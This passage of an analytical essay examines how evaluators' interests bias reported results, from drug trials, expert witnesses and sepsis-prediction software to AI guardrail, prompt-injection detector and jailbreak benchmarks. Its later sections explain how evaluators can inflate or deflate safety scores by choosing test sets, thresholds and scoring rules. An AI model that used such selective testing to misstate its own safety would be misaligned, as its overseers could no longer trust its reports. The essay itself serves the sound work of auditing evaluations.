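The same pattern appears outside psychiatry. *Factors Associated with Results and Conclusions of Trials of Thiazolidinediones*, a study of trials of two diabetes drugs, found less favourable results when a competitor sponsored the trial. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examined industry-funded trials of statins (cholesterol drugs) and found that the odds of a significant result for the test drug were about 20 times as high when its maker had paid for the trial. The confidence interval runs from 4 to 93, so the direction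 of the effect is much more certain than its size.

### Choosing or switching outcomes

A trial usually measures many things, such as pain, sleep, mood and side effects. Its protocol, the plan researchers write beforehand, names one or a few of these as primary outcomes, which determine whether the trial succeeds. Suppose a drug does nothing and a trial measures ten unrelated outcomes. The chance that at least one significantly favours the drug is 1 - 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. If that happens, a company that can pick its primary outcome after seeing the data can report a success.

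Outsiders rarely see a trial's protocol, but lawsuits over the epilepsy drug gabapentin (Neurontin) made many of its manufacturer's internal documents public. Pfizer and Parke-Davis, which Pfizer acquired in 2000, had tested the drug for migraine, bipolar disorder and two types of pain, none of which regulators had approved it to treat. Researchers compared the protocols with the published articles and found that the primary outcomes differed in 8 of 12, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

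The Pharma Letter's *Pfizer disputes NEJM findings of skewing data on Neurontin* reports that the protocols of the published trials of gabapentin (Neurontin) named 21 primary outcomes. The articles left out six of these and demoted another four to secondary outcomes. They presented 28 primary outcomes in total, 12 of them new. Of the eight published trials that reported a significant benefit, five had changed the primary outcome.

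Pfizer denied trying to mislead doctors. In a statement quoted by ABC News' *Trial Data on Anti-Seizure Drug Might Have Been Manipulated*, it pointed out that the study had grown out of a report written for litigation. This is a fair reason to consider the researchers' own interests, but it doesn't explain why the published outcomes differed from the planned ones. However, the study covers only one drug, which lawyers had already singled out.

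### Choosing which trials to publish

A company seeking US approval for a drug must register the trials it intends to rely on with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then report the results using the methods it set out in advance. The FDA's files therefore include trials that never appeared in a journal. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared these files with the published literature for 12 antidepressants, covering 74 trials and 12,564 patients.

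| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every published article would have found positive results in 48 of 51 trials, or 94%. The FDA counted 38 of 74 as positive, or 51%. The drugs' average effect was 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher than the 0.31 in the FDA's data. These effects are measured relative to the spread of patients' scores, so they aren't on the same scale as Oostrom's. Every drug still beat placebo in the FDA's data, though by less than the journals suggested.

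We can also roughly separate the effect of leaving out trials from the effect of reporting their results differently. Using the FDA's results for only the trials that reached a journal, the average effect is 0.37. Leaving out trials therefore accounts for the rise from 0.31 to 0.37, and differences between the journals' results and the FDA's account for the rise from 0.37 to 0.41. For the 11 trials published as positive despite the FDA's judgement, the articles highlighted a favourable result as if it were the primary outcome, and nine of them omitted the actual primary outcome.

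Companies sponsored all 74 trials, so the study can't show whether independent researchers would have published more of their failures. Turner and colleagues also couldn't tell whether companies had withheld the missing trials or journals had rejected them. Oostrom's comparison helps with both questions because she found a clear link between good results and publication only for sponsored drugs.

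The FDA's files also provide a check on Oostrom's assumption about unpublished trials. Turner and colleagues found about three trials for every two that had been published, far fewer than the four for every one that she assumed. Most of Oostrom's trials took place after the drug's approval, when companies may publish a smaller share of their trials. But if post-approval trials went unpublished at a similar rate, selective publication would explain considerably less than 90% of the sponsorship effect.

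Publication has improved since then. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the exercise for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%), compared with 11% of negative trials for the older drugs. The exaggeration halved, from 0.10 to 0.05, and disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. Two of the remaining negative trials appeared together in one positive article, which pooled their data and used a different method of handling dropouts from the one planned.

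### Four tests and one report

Suppose a company tests its product four times against a competitor's equally good product and publishes the best result. Each test has a standard error of 0.15, so chance typically moves the result up or down by about that much. (A drug trial with about 90 patients in each group has roughly this standard error, if we measure the advantage in standard deviations of patients' scores.)

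Each result is a random draw from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The largest of four independent draws averages 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so the published advantage will average 1.03 × 0.15, or about 0.15, even though the true advantage is zero. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of tests.

| Tests run | Average of the largest draw | Average published advantage | Chance that the published test significantly favours the product |
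|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 5% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.15 | 10% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.23 | 22% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.28 | 40% |

A reader can't detect this from the published test. Suppose the report gives an advantage of 0.15, with a 95% interval of -0.14 to 0.44. A company whose product really was better by 0.15, and which ran a single test and published it regardless of the result, could easily produce an identical report. In both cases the methods may be sound and the data real, and an auditor who repeated the analysis would get the same number. The cases differ only in that the first company has three other tests it did not publish.

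Pooling published results makes the mistake more convincing. If ten such reports appear, a reviewer who combines them will typically get an advantage of about 0.15, with an interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.25, and conclude that the product is better. A large collection of reports can contain clues to selective reporting, such as results that vary less than expected by chance. However, Turner and colleagues noted in the 2008 study that no available statistical test could reliably detect selective reporting or rule it out.

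An independent test would show no advantage on average, but a single one has the same standard error and often wouldn't show whether the advantage is real. Larger tests help more, because quadrupling the number of patients halves the standard error. Publishing the best of four would then exaggerate the advantage by about 0.08 instead of 0.15. This may be one reason Oostrom's estimate fell when she gave larger trials more weight.

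### Conclusions that go beyond the results

Even when a company publishes a trial with its planned outcomes, the authors can describe the results too favourably. Vedula, Goldman and colleagues (2012) re-examined the gabapentin documents, more than 20,000 pages of them, in *Implementation of a publication strategy in the context of reporting biases*. In the publications from 8 of 12 trials, they found what they call spin, where the authors explained away unfavourable findings or overemphasised favourable ones.

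One article's conclusions didn't match the findings in the company's internal research report. In another, the authors concluded that the treatment worked although the study had no control group. A third emphasised significant secondary outcomes after the primary outcome had come out negative.

The documents also contain evidence of why this happened. A 1996 marketing assessment for migraine recommended running trials in the United States solely for publication, not to seek regulatory approval, and publishing the results "if positive". Later, a medical writing company drew up key messages for articles on gabapentin, apparently from a branding guide.

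One trial of gabapentin for nerve pain shows how a poor result could end up supporting the drug. The drug company had an internal report of the negative findings by February 2000. It didn't submit a manuscript until March 2002, and two journals rejected it. By then a writing company had drafted a review article on gabapentin for nerve pain. The published review, which appeared in January 2003, combined the trial's data with data from four other company trials and claimed an overall benefit. It didn't acknowledge the writing company's contribution.

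Vedula and colleagues had their own conflict of interest, because the senior author had written an expert report for the plaintiffs suing Pfizer. But the documents are public, so other researchers can check their interpretation. The Cochrane review found that conclusions match results less often in sponsored trials, which suggests that the gabapentin case was not unique, although that finding is fragile.

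Readers are more likely to catch an overstated conclusion than a missing trial, because they can compare the conclusion with the results in the same article. Heres and colleagues recommend that journal reviewers make this comparison for abstracts, since many doctors read nothing else. The comparison won't help if the article omits the planned outcome, as nine of the antidepressant articles did.

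## Do interested evaluators outside medicine show the same bias?

A drug company that sponsors a trial usually has two reasons to want a good result. It will earn money if the drug sells, and its staff have spent years on the drug and believe in it. Researchers can rarely separate the two in a drug trial. The distinction matters in AI because some evaluators have only one of them. A contractor can take a developer's fee without caring about the model, while an academic who releases a free test earns nothing from it but may still want the test to look good.

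Researchers have looked for bias in work that resembles AI testing more closely than drug trials do, such as scoring cases against a checklist, measuring the accuracy of prediction software and reporting on cyberattacks. Most compared evaluators who already had different interests, but in one study of expert witnesses in the United States, researchers assigned the interest at random.

### Expert witnesses who scored the same files

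Some American states can detain sex offenders after their sentences end if a court considers them dangerous enough. Often, the prosecution and the defence each hire a psychologist or psychiatrist to assess the risk. In real cases, the prosecution's experts tended to give higher risk scores than the defence's. This could happen without biased scoring if lawyers hire experts who already agree with them.

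In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment to rule this out. They offered experts free training on two scoring tools in exchange for a later day of paid work, and 108 came back for the second part. A lawyer met them for 15 minutes and claimed to work for either the prosecution or the defence. The side was chosen at random, according to the experiment's conference abstract (AAFS, 2014). All the experts then scored the same offenders' files from old cases. Only four of the 108 guessed that the job was a sham, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*.

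With one of the tools, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, the expert judges traits such as lack of remorse and gives a score out of 40. On each of the three main files, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution scored the offender about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest gap was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of that size means a prosecution expert will score higher than a defence expert in about 73% of pairings, compared with 50% if the side makes no difference. Pacific Standard reports that the prosecution's expert scored more than six points higher in 29% of pairings, whereas ordinary scoring error would produce a gap that large in less than 3%. Six points can matter because many experts treat a score of 30 as the mark of a psychopath.

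The other tool, the Static-99R, leaves less to judgement because it mostly counts facts such as age and previous convictions. The gap was smaller with this tool. *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools* (2013), a blog post about the experiment, notes that the difference was statistically significant for only one of the four files.

The two groups of experts differed only in whom they thought they were working for and what that person told them. Both earned the same $400, which the researchers had offered before anyone knew which side each expert would be on, so the size of the fee can't explain these results. The experts also hadn't designed the tools and had no history with the offenders.

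The difference in scores has more than one possible explanation. In both roles, the lawyer hinted at more work if the day went well, so some experts may have hoped to please a future client. He also described the cases from his own side's point of view, and they may have found him persuasive. There was no neutral group, so we don't know whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's too low, or both. The experts also worked only from files. In a real case they would have to defend their scores under cross-examination, but they would also spend much longer with the lawyers.

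Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* summarises another experiment, in which experts favoured the side that hired them only under some conditions.

Experts who agree on a score can still report it differently. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* describes a survey of 109 experts who assess sex offenders' risk of reoffending. Those who usually worked for the prosecution were more likely to compare an offender with a high-risk group, which makes the same score look more alarming. The experts were not randomly assigned to a side, so lawyers may have chosen them because they already reported scores this way.

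Murrie and Boccaccini later sent the participants their scores and asked who was most vulnerable to this bias. Public employees suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones. An evaluator's sincere denial is therefore not evidence that a client had no influence.

### Designers who test their own tools

Courts and hospitals use checklists to predict who will become violent. The designers can make money from manuals, training courses and work as expert witnesses, and they also build their reputations on the checklists.

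*Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment* (Singh, Grann and Fazel, 2013) compared designers' tests of their own tools with tests by other researchers. Its 104 samples covered nine tools and 30,165 people, and 12 of the samples came from studies that the tools' designers had co-authored. It measured accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a tool flags someone who goes on to offend, divided by the odds that it flags someone who doesn't. A useless tool scores 1.

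The designers' studies gave a pooled odds ratio of 6.22 (95% interval 4.68 to 8.26), and the independent studies gave 3.08 (2.45 to 3.88). If a tool flags 40 of every 100 people who don't offend, an odds ratio of 3.08 means it flags about 67 of every 100 who do, and a ratio of 6.22 means it flags about 81.

The apparent bias is large, but the result is fragile. Most of the tools sort people into low, moderate and high risk, and the main analysis counted moderate as flagged. When Singh and colleagues counted it as not flagged, the estimated gap between designers and others fell from a factor of about 2.3 to about 1.4, which could easily be due to chance. Adjusting for the type of offence and for the age and ethnicity of the people assessed raised the estimate to about 2.8 but made it so imprecise that it was no longer statistically significant.

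A more serious objection is that designers and independent researchers mostly tested different tools. Two of the nine tools, including the psychopathy checklist from the courtroom experiment, account for 32 of the 92 independent samples and none of the designers' samples. That checklist began as a measure of personality, so it may well predict violence less accurately than a tool built for the purpose. Both tools calculate a score from a fixed formula. Among tools that guide a clinician's judgement instead, the designers' ratio was still higher, at 8.60 against 5.07, but the comparison includes only six designers' samples and isn't significant either. Singh and colleagues couldn't compare designers with others on a single tool because no tool had more than three samples from its designers.

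Earlier reviews had disagreed about whether the effect exists. One found that designers reported higher accuracy for three tools. Two others found no difference, but tool designers were involved in both. Designers of two of the tools co-wrote one review, and designers of other tools supervised the other, a master's thesis. Three reviews are too few to show a pattern, but they do show that independent reviewers can be hard to find.

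Designers might publish better results because they leave out the bad ones. They might also use the tool more carefully, by training the raters well and following the manual. Singh and colleagues found no sign that training explained the gap, but studies reported training for only 37 of the 104 samples. If careful use is the reason, the designers' figures are correct for their own studies but too optimistic for an ordinary hospital.

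Designers have both money and pride at stake, so the study can't separate their effects. People who translated the tools into other languages often have a looser kind of ownership. When Singh and colleagues counted them as designers, the ratio for the group fell from 6.22 to 4.45, so translators' own results must have been closer to everyone else's. This fits the idea that a weaker stake produces a weaker effect, but it doesn't show which stake matters.

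### Research groups with nothing to sell

Academic research on free tools is the clearest place to look for bias that comes from attachment to a method rather than from money. In software defect prediction, for example, researchers train programs to guess which parts of a piece of software contain bugs. They publish comparisons of different methods, much as AI researchers do with benchmarks.

In *Researcher Bias*, Shepperd, Bowes and Hall (2014) collected 600 results from 42 of these studies and estimated how much of the variation in accuracy was associated with the prediction method, the dataset, the code measurements, and the research group. The group accounted for 31% of the variation and the method for 1.3%, even though many such studies are meant to find the best method.

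Tantithamthavorn, McIntosh and colleagues objected in 2016 that each research group tends to reuse the same datasets and measurements, so a statistical model can attribute the effect of the data to the group. They re-analysed results from one family of datasets and found that the choice of measurements mattered more than the group did. Shepperd, Hall and Bowes replied that the re-analysis covered only 21% of their data. In a larger subset, the group still mattered more than the method.

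The exchange provides good evidence that results depend on who does the work, but much less evidence of bias. Some groups may be better at tuning their programs or may choose easier data. The original study did not test whether groups favoured methods they had invented, so its data do not establish the "bias" in its title.

Still, if two academic teams with nothing to sell can get very different results, a difference between one company's results and one outside tester's is weak evidence that the company's interest caused the difference. Researchers would need several testers of each kind to separate the effect of commercial interest from ordinary variation between testers.

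### Epic's accuracy figures and its customers' results

Epic Systems sells patient-record software to a large share of American hospitals, along with programs that predict which patients will become seriously ill. One predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version. AUROC is the chance that the program gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so random guessing would score 0.5.

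*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the program on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The program missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays.

Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, nevertheless said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he explained that Epic had used hospital bills to identify sepsis patients and had dated the onset from when a clinician acted. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and ignored risk scores that came after a clinician had stepped in. Because antibiotics were one of the program's inputs, it could do well on Epic's test partly by detecting that a doctor already suspected an infection.

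A later study of the program's second version shows how much such choices can change the figure. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran it on 198,494 hospital visits without showing clinicians the scores. Its accuracy was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. Under the definition that gave 0.89, accuracy fell to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a lactic acid test, a common step when sepsis is suspected. This drop of 0.14 is about as large as the gap between Michigan's result and the bottom of Epic's range. A company could therefore get a flattering result through its choice of definition and timing, without misreporting anything.

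*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled the results of outside studies of several of Epic's other programs and compared them with Epic's own figures.

| What the program predicts | Epic's figure | Outside studies, pooled | Outside studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
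| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |

The outside result is lower every time, but some of the gaps are smaller than they look. Two of the three outside studies of the end-of-life program covered only cancer patients, and it's harder to rank patients by risk when nearly all of them are seriously ill. The third study covered people aged 65 or older in the community and found a score of 0.82, which about halves the gap. Results also varied a lot between hospitals. The first sepsis program scored 0.54 at one site and 0.72 at two others.

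Prediction programs often do worse at new hospitals, whoever made them. Patel and colleagues list ordinary reasons, such as different patients and programs that have learned the quirks of their original data. To show that Epic's commercial interest inflated its figures, someone would have to compare this fall in accuracy with the fall for similar programs built by academics who weren't selling them. The review doesn't make this comparison, so it gives buyers a reason to expect less than the advertised figure but is weaker evidence about why.

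In another recent case, the developer's figure held up. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second sepsis program on 227,091 visits at four health systems. Its accuracy ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, while Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86. The first version did worse than the second at all four systems, so an easier test can't explain the whole improvement. By then Epic had reason to expect outside checks, which may have made it more careful, but the study doesn't test this.

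The agreement has limits. All four systems had first tuned the program on their own patients' records. They also followed Epic's advice to leave out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count result, which removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. Even with a good AUROC, at the alert setting the researchers chose, staff would have had to check between 21 and 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours.

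### Which attacks do security companies report?

Security vendors publish free reports on hacking campaigns they have investigated. These reports advertise the vendors' skill to people who might buy their protection or private research. Antivirus product testing has written standards, but vendors can choose which attacks to write about.

In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2021) expected cybersecurity companies to report mainly on attacks against rich organisations and neglect those against campaigners, journalists and charities, who can't afford expensive protection. They collected 629 company reports published from 2009 to 2018, along with 71 from independent research centres. Only 82 of the company reports, or 13%, mentioned an attack on civil society, and 22 made it their main subject. Eight followed the use of commercial spyware against particular targets, although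 Citizen Lab, a research centre at the University of Toronto, had found signs of such spyware in 51 countries by 2018.

The companies also mostly blamed governments that their customers, mainly in North America, already feared. Of the 40 cases in which they linked an attack on civil society to a government, 35 involved China, Russia or Iran. The independent centres linked six campaigns to those three countries and 11 to others, including Mexico, Ethiopia and Saudi Arabia.

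Nobody knows what share of all attacks hits civil society, so 13% might be too low or about right. The independent reports can't settle this because the centres that wrote them specialise in attacks on civil society, as Maschmeyer and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers also had an interest, because one of them, Deibert, directs Citizen Lab, which supplied all three of the paper's case studies, yet the paper declares no conflicts of interest.

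Evidence from the companies themselves is more convincing. The security company SecureWorks found that 36% of the targets in a 2016 campaign by the Russian hacking group APT28 belonged to civil society. Yet only 15 of the 57 company reports on APT28 mentioned such targets, and only two focused on them.

This resembles the selective publication of drug trials, except that the companies select topics rather than results. Unlike the designers of violence-risk tools, the companies aren't defending something they invented, so money is a more plausible explanation than attachment. But the study is observational and can't rule out that the companies' researchers find sophisticated attacks more interesting.

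Companies may also see few attacks on people who don't buy their products. This would still result from how they earn their money, but nobody would have to decide against publishing. One case suggests this isn't the whole explanation. Five company reports covered a hacking group called Tropic Trooper, and none mentioned civil society. In the most recent, Trend Micro described the group's targets as government, healthcare, transport and high-tech industries. The report's list of technical evidence included a web address imitating a Tibetan news site, but the report didn't discuss it.

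## Which way should each kind of AI evaluator be expected to lean?

The research on drug trials, expert witnesses and security reports suggests that we can guess which way an evaluator's results will lean from which result would benefit the evaluator. Drug companies usually gain from reassuring results because they sell the product under test. Many AI evaluators don't sell the model they test, and some gain from alarming results.

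X-ray readings for American coal miners lean in both directions, depending on who hired the doctor. Friedman and colleagues analysed 63,780 X-rays from a federal programme for black lung disease, according to Health Imaging's *‘Alarming’ bias among doctors analyzing chest X-rays for black lung disease*. Doctors hired by employers read 84.4% as negative, doctors hired by the Department of Labor 63.2%, and doctors hired by miners 51.3%. As with expert witnesses in real court cases, each side may have hired doctors who already agreed with it, but anyone relying on the reports has to allow for the lean whether it came from hiring choices or from the doctors favouring whoever hired them.

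### Who gains from which result?

A security vendor that compares its guardrail with competitors' products gains if its own product wins. Such a comparison closely resembles a drug company's trial of its own drug against a competitor's, so we should expect a similar pattern, in which vendors tend to win their own comparisons and their results contradict one another.

A vendor that tests another company's model gains if the model looks dangerous, because worried customers buy protection. Medicine has a similar incentive. In *Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry*, Moynihan, Cooke and colleagues (2013) examined 16 publications in which expert panels revised the definitions of common conditions. Ten widened the definition, so that more people would count as ill, and only one narrowed it. On average, 75% of panel members had declared ties to industry. But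 the study had no comparison group of panels without such ties, and new evidence about risk can be a good reason to widen a definition.

Evaluators can lean very far towards finding danger. PropertyCasualty360's *Asbestos Expert Testimony Doubted* (2004) reported that doctors working for plaintiffs' lawyers had found possible asbestos damage in 95.9% of 492 chest X-rays, while six disinterested doctors found abnormalities in 4.5%. As AuntMinnie's *Part I* explains, the researchers had collected X-rays that the plaintiffs' doctors had already judged positive, so the 95.9% doesn't show how often those doctors find damage in general. The 4.5% does show that other doctors rarely agreed with them.

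A vendor may also test a model with and without the vendor's own guardrail. The vendor gains if the model fails without the guardrail and passes with it, so we should expect its tests to make the unprotected model look less safe than it is and the protected model look safer than it is.

An evaluator who needs a developer's money or access is better off if the model looks safe, or at least if the report doesn't embarrass the developer. This is true even when the fee doesn't depend on the result, because the developer also decides who gets the next contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns of "rubber stamping" when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they assess. Fear of legal trouble can also lead evaluators to narrow their tests or soften their conclusions, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). Narrowed tests are harder for readers to detect than softened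 conclusions, since every sentence in the report may be true.

Nonprofits funded by donations may have the opposite interest, because donors who worry about AI have more reason to pay for testing if the tests keep finding problems. If such a nonprofit also needs a developer's permission to test, its two interests conflict, and we can't tell from research on funding effects which is stronger.

Developers have a commercial incentive to deploy their models, as *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) points out, so their own tests should lean towards finding those models safe. Tests of dangerous capabilities may be an exception, because a developer might want investors to think its model is powerful. Government institutes don't generally lean one way, since their interest depends on what the current government wants.

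### How a choice of tests distorts the result

An evaluator can favour its own interest without fabricating results. Suppose a vendor wants to publish the share of attacks that its guardrail blocks. It can choose from three reasonable test sets, three limits on the false-positive rate and three scoring methods, which makes 27 possible tests. Suppose the guardrail's fair score, meaning its average over all reasonable tests, is 70%. Each test gives the fair score plus some noise, and the vendor publishes the highest result.

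If the tests are independent, the highest of 27 scores averages about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, by the same calculation as for a company that publishes the best of four drug trials. With noise that has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the vendor will publish a score of about 80% on average. The table gives the expected distortion in percentage points.

| Independent tests to choose from | Noise of 2 points | Noise of 5 points | Noise of 10 points |
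|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 4.2 | 8.5 |
| 9 | 3.0 | 7.4 | 14.9 |
| 27 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |

Doubling the noise doubles the distortion, while tripling the number of tests from 9 to 27 increases it by only about a third. The same calculation applies to an evaluator who wants a low number. If a security vendor and a developer each run 27 tests of the same model with noise of 5 points, and the vendor publishes its highest attack success rate while the developer publishes its lowest, the two rates will differ by about 20 points on average.

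A detector's scores on two real tests can differ by far more than ten points. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen prompt injection detectors, each set to flag 1% of harmless inputs by mistake. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in a test set called BIPIA and 2.1% of those in another, AgentDojo. Prismor caught 4.0% on BIPIA and 72.2% on AgentDojo. The makers of either product could therefore accurately report a large lead over the other by choosing which test to cite. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, which helps explain its high score there.

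Evaluators can also choose thresholds and scoring rules. Published evaluations of detectors often use a different threshold for each test set and don't disclose it, according to *Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's report on its own product. The vendor has an interest in criticising other tests, but independent evidence also suggests that these choices matter. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), the best detector depended on the accuracy measure and the limit on false positives. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) got an average attack success rate of 68.3%, 20.0% or 26.8% from the same attacks on the same models, depending on the scoring rule.

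Larger tests only partly solve this problem. Much of the noise in a drug trial comes from having too few patients, and adding messages to an AI test similarly reduces the noise within each test set. But it wouldn't close the gap between BIPIA and AgentDojo.

The table overstates the distortion when the tests resemble one another. If every pair of results has a correlation of 0.5, the distortion from 27 tests with noise of 5 points falls from 10 points to about 7, roughly what eight independent tests would give. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) examines a similar problem, where a developer privately tests several versions of a model and submits the best. Under the correlations it considered, 27 related versions required the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones.

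Publishing many results doesn't remove the distortion either. If a vendor runs 20 independent tests with noise of 5 points and publishes the best ten, the average of those ten will be about 4 points too high. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) proves more generally that a biased reporter can falsely claim an improvement even after publishing half the results.

A team can select favourable results without running every test and knowingly picking the best. It might try a few, decide that the disappointing ones were badly designed, and stop once the result looks right. The number of options also grows quickly. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) describes 3,072 reasonable ways to analyse the data from one software study, only six of which matched the original results on all four outcomes. The original researchers therefore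 had a lot of room to choose selectively, though this doesn't show that they did.

Selection does much less harm if readers know about it. A reader who knows that the vendor chose the best of 27 independent tests, and how noisy they are, can subtract the 10 points that selection is expected to add. The corrected figure is more precise than the result of one random test, because the best of 27 varies only about half as much. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2018), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, showed more generally that selection makes results more informative when readers anticipate it and the noise follows a bell curve. But readers usually don't know how many tests there were. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, similarly complain that analysts rarely report how many investment strategies they tried.

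### Would the effect be larger than in drug trials?

Late-stage drug trials cost millions of dollars, while many AI tests take hours, and a tester can delete a bad result before anyone else knows about it. Similarly, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that companies could choose which scores to make public on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people vote on answers from anonymous models, and that Meta privately tested 27 models there before releasing Llama 4. Picking the best version is normal product development, but luck also affects which version scores highest. When the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, they scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The researchers used models from Cohere, which competes with Meta, so they may also have had an interest in the results.

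Models also change after testing. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that a finding should apply only to the version tested. Updates make exaggeration harder to prove, because if nobody can reproduce a vendor's figure, the vendor can reply that the product has changed.

Few rules require anyone to register an AI test, so outsiders have nothing like the FDA files that revealed the missing antidepressant trials. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets the state recognise independent evaluators. But Kalkar and colleagues note that it doesn't require developers to use them.

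Medical researchers also have clearer standards for comparing results. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that no reasonable medical study would compare three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another. They found that comparisons of attack success rates often have this kind of mismatch. For example, an attack with a 1% chance of working on each independent try has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 tries. Comparing that 60% with another attack's success rate on a single try tells us little about which attack is better.

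Other differences suggest a smaller effect. Liu tested fifteen detectors as a sole author and published the code, whereas repeating trials of fifteen drugs would be expensive. But Liu did not get access to another detector, and outsiders can't test an unreleased model without the developer's agreement. Repeating a vendor's test only checks the vendor's arithmetic. Anyone who runs PIGuard on BIPIA with the same settings should get about 95% again, so outsiders have to run different tests to find out how much the choice of test mattered.

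Exaggerated danger is harder to expose than false reassurance. One working attack disproves a claim that nothing gets through, but a vendor that exaggerates danger can demonstrate a real weakness, which leaves its critics arguing about how often that weakness matters.

We should expect a larger funding effect than in drug trials when a tester can privately run many tests on a system that outsiders can't access. The effect may be smaller for released products that outsiders test often. The Cochrane review's ratio of 1.27 is a poor forecast of the effect's size in either case.

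### Does reputation keep evaluators honest?

An evaluator has little to sell if nobody believes its reports. Suppose a misleading report would bring in $1 million and exposure would cost $10 million in lost business. The report would then be worth the risk only if the chance of exposure were below 10%. Competitors have good reason to check a vendor's figures and may be able to do so at very little cost. Fear of exposure could therefore make evaluators more accurate, especially those with the most business to lose.

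This argument works better for false statements than for selective choices. A vendor that invents a number may lose its customers if someone finds out, but one that uses only the test set on which it does best can reply that the test set is standard, and will probably lose far fewer.

Buyers also struggle to tell which evaluators deserve a good reputation. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes the capabilities behind test scores as a credence good, meaning that buyers can't directly assess their quality. A company that installs a guardrail and notices no successful attacks doesn't know whether the guardrail worked, nobody attacked, or an attack succeeded unnoticed. Buyers also can't easily test a vendor's prediction of disaster, because the vendor looks right if the disaster happens and can credit its product if it doesn't.

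An evaluator may even benefit from a reputation for leniency when the company under test pays it. Kalkar and colleagues compare this arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on the ratings, but the banks chose and paid the agencies. Chowdhury runs an evaluation group, so she has an interest in how this market develops, but the comparison is fair. Reputation should work best when the people who rely on a report also choose the evaluator and can later check the result.

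### Predictions that evidence could contradict

Results vary even among testers with no stake in the outcome, so each prediction below compares several evaluators who have a stake with several outsiders who don't, all testing the same version of the same system.

| Evaluator and situation | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor comparing its guardrail with competitors' | Its product wins more often than in outsiders' tests | Its product wins no more often than in outsiders' tests |
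| Vendor testing another company's model | It reports more danger than outsiders do | It reports the same danger or less |
| Vendor testing a model with and without its guardrail | It reports a larger improvement than outsiders do | Outsiders find an equal or larger improvement |
| Evaluator who needs a developer's money or access | It reports fewer or milder problems than outsiders with the same access | It reports problems that are as many and as severe |
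| Developer testing its own model's safeguards | It reports a lower attack success rate than outsiders do | Outsiders find an equal or lower rate |
| Any interested evaluator, when someone else chooses the test set, threshold and scoring rule | The lean shrinks | The lean stays the same or grows |
| Any interested evaluator, when outsiders often retest the product | The lean shrinks | The lean stays the same or grows |

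## When vendors compare their own guardrails with competitors', who wins?

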